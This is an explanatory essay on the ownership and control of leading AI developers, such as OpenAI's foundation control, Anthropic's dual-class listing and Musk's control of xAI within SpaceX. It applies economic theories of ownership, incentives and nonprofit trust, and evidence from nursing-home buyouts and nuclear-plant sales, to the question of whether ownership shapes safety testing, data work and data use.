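# Who owns AI developers, and whether ownership and incentives change safety, labour and data practices

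## What it means to own an AI developer

An AI developer is an organisation that trains large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all the big developers are companies, but they differ in who holds their shares and who picks their directors. Microsoft has ordinary shareholders, Meta has a founder whose shares carry extra votes, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Critics of the industry argue that these differences matter even to people who own no shares, such as members of the public, the workers who label training data, and the writers and users whose material goes into the models. Others think that competition and the law determine how a developer behaves, and that who owns the shares has little effect.

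Ownership has two parts, the residual claim and control rights. The residual claim is the right to whatever money is left after an organisation has paid its costs. Control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors and to decide the many things that no contract has settled. For example, a developer signs contracts for chips, salaries and data centres, but usually no contract fixes how many weeks of testing a new model gets before release, so whoever has control decides.

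The owner of a corner shop usually both controls it and keeps the profits. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, different people hold these two parts of ownership. When the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price, but neither carries a vote. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported a month earlier in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. So if Anthropic held a model back for extra tests and lost sales, Amazon and Google would bear more than a quarter of the shareholders' loss and have no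 vote on the delay. The founders would lose money too, since each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% financial stake in OpenAI, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it alone appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Even Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, confuses the foundation's stake with its control. He notes the 26% stake in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* and concludes that the foundation has given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

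### The forms

In an ordinary shareholder company, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits. The shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. Microsoft is the clearest example among AI developers.

Shareholders in a founder-controlled company have the same kind of residual claim, but the founder's shares carry more votes. Suppose a founder holds a fraction *e* of all the shares, with ten votes on each, while everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's part of the vote is then 10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*), so the founder can outvote everyone else combined once *e* exceeds 1/11, or about 9% of the equity.

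SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now contains the AI developer xAI, has ten-vote shares of this kind. Musk has far more than the minimum. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put him at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The vote figure changed as SpaceX amended its filing. Fox Business' *SpaceX moves to launch highly anticipated IPO* put it at 85.1%, and a June report by Fortune (2026) put it at 82.4% after the share sale. Any of these percentages lets him elect or remove a majority of the board alone. The arrangement is common outside AI too. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

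A nonprofit has no residual claimants, and its board holds the control rights. It can charge for its work and run a surplus, but a legal rule called the nondistribution constraint forbids it from paying that surplus to the people who control it. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is a nonprofit that trains and publishes its own models.

OpenAI is a nonprofit-controlled company, meaning a business with shareholders whose directors a nonprofit appoints. From 2019 to 2025 it was also a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns above a limit were to go to the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced the new structure, which has no cap, in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He writes that the nonprofit remains in control and that its stake will be worth more the more the company succeeds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion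 in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the stake's value at the end of 2025. A nonprofit owner like this may not distribute profits to its own directors, but it still has good reason to care how large the profits are.

State-owned bodies and cooperatives are rare among developers of large models. A government controls a state-owned body, and any surplus goes back to public funds or into the work. One example is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which trains the Falcon models. A cooperative belongs to its workers, users or suppliers. Each member normally has one vote regardless of how much money they have put in, which makes it hard to raise outside capital.

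### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, although its name suggests a charity. It can have any of the control arrangements above. A nonprofit controls one PBC, OpenAI, while a trust and the founders share control of another, Anthropic. A PBC differs from other for-profit companies in the duty of its directors.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so the relevant law is the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its charter commits it to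 building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The statute doesn't set weights for the interests directors must balance. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a very easy test to meet. A board that studied the risks of a new model would almost certainly pass, whether it released the model because the company needed the revenue or held the model back and gave up the revenue. In practice the duty allows directors to be cautious and gives them some protection from shareholders who object, but it hardly requires caution. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance these interests is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally under the rules on directors' liability,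 so the company can shield that director from paying damages.

Reporting duties are also light. The Delaware Code requires only a statement to shareholders at least every two years, on objectives and standards that the board has chosen. A company's charter or bylaws can also require publication and outside certification, but they don't have to. Ebrahim describes a stricter duty, an annual report to both shareholders and the public.

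Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. According to Open Casebook, ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. PBC directors are therefore better protected from shareholder suits in this respect than other directors are.

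The two thresholds are very different for companies this large. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so 2% of it would have cost $30 billion. Because it is now listed, a $2 million holding is enough. That is about 24,100 shares at the $83 offering price, which a small pension fund or a rich individual could afford. OpenAI's structure page values the foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and a 2% holding $10 billion, more than most investors have. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without fixing a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), and a listing would lower its threshold to $2 million too.

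People outside the company can't bring such a suit. Section 365 also provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is harmed by the company's conduct. A data worker on bad terms, a novelist whose books were used as training data, or a family harmed by a chatbot would have to rely on some other law. The plaintiffs Ebrahim mentions, who are suing OpenAI over psychological manipulation and wrongful death, rely on claims such as negligence, which they could bring against a company of any legal form.

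A company can also stop being a PBC. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outside assessment of its social and environmental impact every year and a published report, which on paper is stricter than Delaware's law. xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and the change became widely known only the following year, when the broadcaster CNBC found it in state records (MediaPost, *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company on 2 February 2026 (InvestmentNews, *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*). SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. Its share sale was the largest ever until Anthropic's overtook it in November (Revell,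 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

### Who owns the main developers

The table gives the position in December 2026. Mistral is the leading French developer and DeepSeek one of the leading Chinese ones.

| Developer | Form | Who has the residual claim | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% (OpenAI's figures for October 2025) | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
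| Anthropic | Listed PBC | Founders, staff, investors and the public; Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% | A trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of most other votes |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed founder-controlled company | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Listed founder-controlled company | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares |
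| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed founder-controlled company | SpaceX's shareholders, Musk the largest | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes at the listing |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | Its shareholders, mostly investment funds | A board that shareholders elect, one vote per share |
| Mistral | Private company | Founders, staff and investors, among them the chip-equipment maker ASML | Founders and investors, through the board |
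| DeepSeek | Private founder-controlled company | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, and other private holders | Liang Wenfeng |
| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Nobody | Its board |

Microsoft is the only one of these nine developers that ordinary shareholders control through ordinary votes. When people blame "shareholders" for what AI companies do, the person in control is often a founder.

The table also leaves out power that comes from contracts. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they have leverage over it because they rent it computing capacity and resell its models. Lichtenberg reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In 2023 Anthropic made 11% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but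 from January to September 2026 they accounted for about 44%. Anthropic warns investors that these partners are also competitors and may put their own computing needs first.

### Two claims about what ownership does

The dispute is about three outcomes: safety, the conditions of data work, and the use of data. Safety covers how thoroughly a developer tests its models, what safeguards it pays for, and whether it will delay or cancel a release. Much of the potential harm is external, meaning that it falls on people outside the company and the company does not pay for it. Data work is the paid human labelling, rating, writing and moderation that developers use to train and check models. The main question about the use of data is whether developers ask or pay the people whose text, pictures and conversations they train on.

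The ecological economists O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent case that ownership drives safety, labour and data practices, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that developers are in an arms race for profit, data and market dominance, and that this race rewards speed, which conflicts with safety. They add that AI supply chains depend on precarious data work in poorer countries while a few companies in rich ones keep the value. They propose that core AI laboratories could become nonprofits under collective ownership. Alternatively, because everyone has a stake in AI, not only the laboratories' employees, governments could nationalise the work or run it jointly, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

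*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) offers a more definite mechanism for data practices. Larger models perform better, which attracts users, but they need more training data. A profit-seeking developer therefore gathers as much data as it can as cheaply as possible, which means paying the people who made it little or nothing. On safety, the paper cites Google, where in 2020 a manager told the company's own ethics researchers to retract a paper on the risks of language models or remove their names from it. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, were soon no longer employed there.

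I'd expect most readers to find some of this persuasive, and the weak point is easy to miss.

Both arguments depend on competition, and a nonprofit laboratory that had to keep up with Google would want the same data and feel the same pressure to hurry. The Google episode shows managers suppressing unwelcome research at a profit-seeking company, but it offers no comparison with a nonprofit. Feldman and colleagues also write that for-profit companies must by definition put profit first, which is wrong for a Delaware PBC. O'Neill and colleagues cite research on businesses in general for the merits of nonprofit and democratic ownership, and they count OpenAI among the companies in the arms race although a nonprofit controls it.

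The rival claim is that competition and law drive the outcomes, whoever owns the developer. If one company slows down, its customers go elsewhere and a competitor releases the risky model anyway. If the law makes every developer pay for the harm it does, or for the data it takes, the cost is the same whether the owner is a founder, a fund or a foundation. Anthropic is a difficult case for people who think ownership matters, since few companies have put more effort into their structure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow the pace of frontier development on its own, only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in having AI improve AI. This is one critic's reading, and a company selling shares has reasons to sound like a normal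 business, but it is consistent with the rival claim.

If ownership matters most, developers with different owners should behave differently even when they face the same rivals and laws. If competition and law matter most, developers should behave much alike, and their conduct should shift when a rival pulls ahead or a court rules against one of them. These predictions are hard to test because founders choose the form of their company. A developer with an unusual charter may be careful because of the charter, or it may have the charter because careful people founded it. A change of form may not settle the question either, because the same person can stay in control. Musk was in charge of xAI throughout its change from benefit corporation to ordinary company to division of SpaceX.

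## Why an owner might cut safety or pay: the economic theory

Economists developed theories of ownership for prisons, schools, nursing homes and farm cooperatives long before AI developers existed. These theories start from the premise that some of what matters most about a product or service is very hard to write into a contract or to check afterwards. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership can affect behaviour even if profit-seeking owners are no greedier than other people.

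### Cost cuts that no contract forbids

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Their main example is a prison. The government can specify the number of meals and the hours of guard training in a contract, but it can't foresee every situation in which a guard might use force or define what makes a good guard. ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service, had a contract that specified the types of staff it should hire. It still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, without breaching the contract.

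In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Ideally, the manager would cut costs until the saving from the last unit of effort exceeded the damage to quality by 1, and would improve quality until the last unit of effort added 1 in value. In symbols, c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where a prime means the effect of a little more effort.

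A private contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without anyone's permission. The contractor keeps the savings while the public bears the damage, so it cuts too far, stopping only when another dollar of effort would save just one dollar (c′(e) = 1). To be paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore improves the prison too little, stopping when its half of the gain from another dollar of effort falls to one dollar (½β′(i) = 1).

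A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government weighs the damage before it approves a saving, so the manager can earn a reward only from the net gain. The government can also replace the manager and keep using some of the manager's ideas. If λ is the fraction of the gain that depends on keeping this manager, the manager receives λ/2 of the gain and stops adding effort when (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. Because public managers receive only part of the gain, they put too little effort into both kinds of change.

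For example, suppose one more dollar of effort would save $1.50 but do $0.80 of damage to quality. The net gain of $0.70 is less than the effort costs, so the effort isn't worthwhile. A private contractor goes ahead anyway because it compares only the $1.50 saving with the $1 of effort, while a public manager would get at most $0.35 and doesn't. Now suppose a dollar of effort would improve quality by $2.50. The private contractor gets $1.25 and makes the improvement. A public manager with λ = 0.6 gets $0.75 and doesn't, although the public would have gained.

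In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. Public ownership is better when the damage from cost cuts is almost as large as the savings, provided that quality improvements matter little or that public managers have nearly as much reason as private owners to make them. Hart and colleagues think prisons probably fit this description, but that rubbish collection doesn't because a careless contractor can do little damage there.

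The theory's central assumption, that contracts are incomplete, holds well for AI safety. A government could require a developer to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it could hardly specify how hard the testers must try or list every warning sign that should stop a release. American prison standards have a similar weakness. They typically require a written policy without specifying what it must contain.

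Other assumptions in the model also fit AI badly, and mostly the real situation is worse than the model assumes. Hart and colleagues assume that a public-spirited government buys the service on behalf of everyone it affects, can see what the contractor does even if it couldn't prove it in court, and can pay for improvements. People outside an AI developer often can't see how thoroughly it tested a model, and no single buyer represents the people an accident would hurt. An owner who makes a model safer for strangers may therefore earn nothing for it, while the prison contractor would have received half the value of an improvement. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. They mention untrained prison guards as a possible exception, and skipping a safety test could be a much larger one.

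The model explains weak safety better than it explains low pay. An hourly wage is easy to specify in a contract, so a developer that wanted its suppliers to pay data workers more could require it. Hart and colleagues do report that private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because public guards earned about 15% more than private ones, partly due to a union premium and partly because private staff were less qualified. A private owner has a strong reason to look for such savings, but how much it can save depends on the workers' bargaining power.

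### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Even owners who want safety may get too little of it if they reward their staff for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with a dispute about teachers' pay. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Critics preferred a fixed salary to a bonus based on the few things a test can measure.

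In the model, an employee divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it can't. In the teaching example, a bonus for task 1 is worth paying only if

B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the employee's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each additional unit of measured work. For example, if an extra hour spent raising a model's benchmark scores takes half an hour away from safety testing, a bonus for scores makes sense only if the hour is worth more to the employer than the half hour of testing.

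Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract sometimes has no bonus at all. This is true when the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the employee can switch freely between the tasks. People on a fixed wage will do a certain amount of work willingly, and since they don't mind how they divide it, they follow instructions. Any bonus, however small, gives them a reason to put all their effort into the measured task. This may be why people who hire a builder to renovate their home rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and annoying. With a bonus, the builder would hurry and take less care.

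These conditions are common in AI. Revenue, user numbers, benchmark scores and release dates are easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how thorough a safety test was, and an avoided accident leaves no record. Commercial work and safety work also often need the same engineers and chips. The extreme result fits AI less well, because safety can be partly measured. A developer can run standard tests for dangerous abilities and reward staff for good results, although staff may then work towards the tests, as the teachers did.

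This argument applies even if the owner doesn't want profit. A nonprofit that paid its managers for growth would have the same problem. Even at OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, staff hold shares and gain when the company's value rises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive one remedy, which is to give measurable tasks to one person and unmeasurable ones to another. A developer could give safety testing to a separate team on fixed pay. That would keep the team's attention on testing, but it would not protect the team's computing budget or the release date.

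Ownership can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that business owners have a reason to look after the business's long-term value, so they can have strong short-term rewards without neglecting it. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically get no incentive pay. By this logic, a founder with a large stake should guard an AI developer's reputation better than a hired manager on an annual bonus would. But a founder's stake is a reason to protect the company's value, and losses to outsiders reduce that value only if they also lead to losses for the company.

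The argument about measurement also applies to data work. A labeller who is paid per item has a reason to rush, so a developer that wants careful labels has to check them closely or pay labellers for their time instead.

### Why people might trust a nonprofit

In 1980 the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of contract failure, meaning that buyers can't tell whether they got what they paid for. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) calls this the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. For example, families who pay for a nursing home can't watch how the staff treat their relatives. The managers of a nonprofit home have less to gain from cheating these families, because a rule called the nondistribution constraint bars managers from keeping the surplus.

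Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a simple model. A founder sells a product, then chooses its quality. Buyers can't sue over poor quality because a court couldn't verify it. Better quality costs more, but poor quality brings the founder a non-monetary loss, such as a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. This loss is *b* for each unit of missing quality, and c(q) is the cost of quality *q*.

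The founder of a for-profit company keeps every dollar saved, and so raises quality only until the next unit costs *b*, or c′(q) = b. The founder of a nonprofit can spend the surplus only on comforts at work, such as better offices or longer holidays. If the founder values a dollar spent this way at only *d*, with *d* below 1, the condition becomes d × c′(q) = b. The nonprofit founder gains less from cutting quality, and so chooses a higher quality. For example, if costs rise with the square of quality and *d* is 0.5, the nonprofit supplies twice the quality that the for-profit company does.

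Even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit, because buyers will pay more if they expect better quality. Glaeser and Shleifer add two conditions that are a problem for AI developers. The promise of quality is believable only if the founder can't later turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company and take the profits. And a very profitable organisation is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because perks such as office comforts give a founder little extra pleasure once profits are very large. OpenAI has already dropped the cap on its investors' returns, and the owners of a company as valuable as Anthropic would have to give up a lot of money for a reputation for trustworthiness.

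AI buyers can't easily judge how well a developer tests its models, so the theory of contract failure partly applies to them. But the theory also requires buyers to care enough about that hidden quality to pay for it. Parents care a great deal about how a nursery treats their child, but a programmer who subscribes to a coding assistant may not pay more to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the same model for a cyberattack. The theory works better for donors who give money because they want AI to be safe for everyone. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* similarly argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers.

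It's also uncertain how low *d* is at an AI laboratory. Many researchers would probably enjoy more computing power and the chance to build the world's most capable model almost as much as cash. A nonprofit is free to spend its surplus on both of those aims. The nondistribution constraint also doesn't cover staff and investors who hold shares in a company that the nonprofit controls.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) objects more generally, concluding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy and that it's a mistake to compare nonprofit and for-profit managers only by what each would gain from cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer's model can accommodate part of this objection. Its nonprofit founder behaves better only because cutting quality also brings some loss, *b*, to weigh against the gain. If *b* were zero, both founders would cut quality as far as they could.

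### A worked example: dropping a safety test

This example uses invented numbers and adds rivalry and concern for outsiders to Glaeser and Shleifer's comparison. A developer can save S = 10 by dropping a safety test. It would then lose b = 4 on average through damaged reputation, lost customers and legal claims, and outsiders would suffer harm of h = 26. The total harm of 30 is three times the saving, so the test is worth keeping.

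The owner can enjoy a share *d* of the saving, gives harm to outsiders a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and values being ahead of rivals at *r*. The owner drops the test if

dS + r > b + ah.

| Owner | d | r | a | b | Gain from dropping the test | Loss | Drops it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Nonprofit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Nonprofit in a race | 0.3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
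| Nonprofit in a race, committed to outsiders | 0.3 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 11 | 17 | No |
| Profit-seeking, with more liability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 12 | No |

The nonprofit in the second row cares no more about outsiders than the profit-seeking owner does. It keeps the test only because it can't do much with the money, so a race easily changes its decision. People can want to be first even if they can't keep the profits.

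In the fourth row, the owners keep the test because they care about outsiders, and a weight of 0.27 would be enough. Owners can have this concern without running a nonprofit. A profit-seeking owner outside a race who gave outsiders a weight of 0.5 would also keep the test, because dropping it would bring a loss of 17 and a gain of 10. Glaeser and Shleifer make the same point with Mother Teresa, who could presumably have convinced everyone of her devotion to the poor even if she had run a for-profit company.

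In the last row, the law makes the developer pay for more of the harm, and even the most selfish owner in the table keeps the test. So liability can have the same effect as ownership, if it is large enough. If the profit-seeking owner were also in a race, it would gain 18 by dropping the test, and a loss of 12 would not be enough to deter it. If the developer had to pay for all 30 of the harm, every owner here would keep the test, with or without a race.

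Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer, so the example can't be used to estimate how much ownership matters in practice. It does separate two features that people often conflate when they praise nonprofit control. The nondistribution constraint lowers *d*, while choosing directors who care about the public raises *a*, and an organisation can have either one without the other.

### Why investors usually own companies

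Nonprofits may have better incentives, yet few large developers are nonprofits. *The Ownership of Enterprise* (Hansmann 1996) offers a general explanation of who owns firms. As *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) restates it, a firm's owners usually come from among its patrons, the people who sell it something (capital, labour or supplies) or buy from it. One group of patrons owns the firm and the others deal with it by contract, and both arrangements have costs.

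Contracts are costly for patrons when the firm has market power over them, when they can't easily leave, or when it knows things they don't. Ownership is costly when the owners can't bear the risk, can't keep an eye on the managers, or disagree among themselves. If group *j* owns the firm, the total is roughly

cost of ownership for group *j* + costs of contracting with every other group.

Hansmann expects ownership to go to the group for which this total is lowest. In most industries that group is the investors. They are often no better than anyone else at supervising managers, but they disagree less than other groups because they mostly want the same thing, a return on their money. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's work, gives his example of a four-storey cooperative building with a broken lift. If the residents of the lower two floors don't use the lift and outnumber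 those above, they will vote for the cheapest repair over the quickest, even if the delay harms the people upstairs by more than the building saves.

Much of this theory fits AI developers. They need enormous amounts of capital, and investors want some protection before they provide it. Users would make poor owners because there are hundreds of millions of them and most have little at stake. Data workers may have stronger reasons to want ownership, since buyers can push down pay where a few of them dominate the market for that labour. Hansmann sees supplier-owned cooperatives as one response to such power. But data workers who live in different countries and work on short contracts would find it hard to organise and to supervise managers.

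The theory has a large gap on safety and training data because it counts only the costs to patrons, the people who deal with the firm. A novelist whose book a developer copied without asking never dealt with it, and neither did the victim of a cyberattack that used its model. The form of ownership that costs patrons least may therefore be bad for everyone else. Hansmann's theory explains which forms tend to survive, but it doesn't show that they are good for society. Outsiders usually have to rely on the law instead. Even for customers, who are patrons, a review of *The Ownership of Enterprise* mentions consumer-protection and product-liability rules as alternatives to owning the firm.

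Owners normally hold both control and the right to profits, because control lets them act on the incentive that profits give them. But Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic without any votes. Investors evidently accept much less control than Hansmann's account would suggest, at least when they expect the company to grow very fast.

### The case for profit-seeking owners

Profit can be a reason to be careful, because a company that expects to sell for many years loses future income if customers stop trusting it. This loss raises *b* in the worked example. Glaeser and Shleifer count reputation and competition as substitutes for nonprofit status and think they are enough for most products. Luxury carmakers, for instance, protect their reputations without being nonprofits. A bank that buys an AI system will care whether the system leaks customer records, and can switch developers if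 it does.

Hart and colleagues also argue that private owners have exactly the right incentives, and public management does worse, when buyers can judge quality and many suppliers compete at every level of it. An owner who cuts corners then gets a lower price, and one who improves the product gets a higher price. This supports the defence of competition, which should make models more reliable in ways that customers notice. But competition gives no such reward for preventing harm to other people, and may put a developer that spends time on it at a disadvantage, which is the worry about an arms race.

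The strongest practical argument for investor ownership is probably that it raises capital. A nonprofit can borrow and ask for donations, but it can't sell shares in its future profits, and few donors could pay for as much computing as Anthropic has committed to buy. A developer that can't afford to train leading models also has less chance to study their risks at first hand, so people who want careful developers at the frontier have a reason to accept profit-seeking investors. But those investors have expectations, so it matters how much control they get in return for their money.

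Public ownership also has weaknesses. In the prison model, public managers have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, attributes these to a lack of control rights and to softer budgets, since managers can expect the government to cover overspending. Politicians may also use public bodies to give well-paid jobs to their supporters. Hart and colleagues treat this patronage as a reason to privatise, but they consider corruption in awarding contracts a reason to keep services public.

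They also reach opposite conclusions about two services that AI may come to resemble. They would leave weapons design to private companies, because innovation matters a great deal and the government can write clear performance requirements. They would keep the armed forces public, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or to use them against the country. The argument for private weapons design applies quite well to making AI more capable, where a buyer can check the results. It applies less well to safety, because a government can test whether a missile hits its target but has no equally good test of how an AI model will behave once millions of people use it.

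## What happened in other industries when owners differed

Economic theory makes conflicting predictions about profit-seeking owners, because the predictions depend largely on who can see the quality of the work and who can punish a careless owner. Comparing AI developers can't yet show which predictions are right, since there are only a few big developers and no two differ only in who owns them. Nursing homes, power plants and waterworks offer better evidence, because thousands of them work under the same rules with different owners, and many have changed owners.

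Comparing averages across types of owner can mislead, because an investor may buy a nursing home that was already getting worse, and a government may run a hospital that no company wants. Researchers therefore try to follow the same site before and after a sale, or to compare sites that are alike in most other ways.

### Two waves of sales with different results

Private equity firms are investment funds that buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that going to an American nursing home owned by such a firm raised a patient's risk of death during the stay or the 90 days after it by 11%.

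The 2023 working version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The patients in the sample were 4.2 million people on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, who came for short stays, usually after hospital treatment.

The homes began to admit healthier patients after a buyout, which makes the new owners look better than they were. A comparison that adjusts only for recorded differences between patients shows a rise in deaths of just 2%. To deal with the rest, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to pick a home near where they live. For each patient, they compared the distance to the nearest private-equity home with the distance to the nearest other home. In the half of patients for whom private equity was relatively close, 24% went to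 one of its homes, against 4% in the other half. The two halves were nearly identical in age, sex and health, so any difference in their death rates probably came from the homes. In simplified form, the estimate is

difference in death rates ÷ difference in the share who went to a private-equity home.

An 11% rise means about 2 extra deaths per 100 patients, because roughly one in six died within the period anyway. But if 20 more patients in every 100 go to a private-equity home, the death rate of the whole nearby group rises by just 0.4 per 100. Detecting a difference that small requires a very large sample.

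Strictly, the 11% applies to people who go to whichever home is closer, who may be the least able to shop around. Gupta and colleagues extended the result to the average patient in their sample and got a similar figure, 2.3 deaths per 100, though this required further assumptions. Another weakness is that the funds favoured larger, urban homes with poor ratings. The homes showed no sign of getting worse before the sale, but the funds may still have chosen them for reasons that no data set records.

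The study also left out nonprofit homes, so it shows that profit-seeking owners can differ a lot from one another, but not that nonprofits are safer. Private equity does not always do harm. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found better workplace safety after buyouts in other industries, and a study of five Ohio nursing-home chains that found little decline in quality.

Under the new owners, hours worked by nursing assistants and practical nurses, who give most of the daily care, fell by about 3% per patient, while hours worked by registered nurses rose by about 10%. Medicare checks whether a home has enough registered nurses, so the owners cut where the rules were looser, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measurable tasks would predict. Using earlier research on staffing, Gupta and colleagues estimate that these cuts would add about 0.25 deaths per 100 patients, only an eighth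 of the additional deaths.

Debt may explain more. After a buyout, interest payments more than tripled and rents rose by about 77%. Ratings and staffing fell further at nursing homes that already had large liabilities. The Carlyle Group, for example, bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and borrowed three-quarters of the price. Four years later it sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion, and ManorCare had to pay rent on the buildings. The chain couldn't keep up with its payments and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

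When American electricity markets opened to competition around 2000, utilities that had charged regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers, whose revenue depended on market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at the reactors that utilities kept, and found that safety at the sold reactors improved.

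In a summary of the research, Hausman reports that after nuclear reactors were sold, they had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. Hausman also cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that the same sales raised output by 10 percentage points, so the safety gains didn't come from running the reactors less.

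This result is less certain than the one for nursing homes, because unsafe events at reactors are rare and a few of them can change the estimate. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods for emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures. Their corrections made the estimated improvement much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 it could easily have been due to chance. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The cautious reading is that the sales did no measurable harm.

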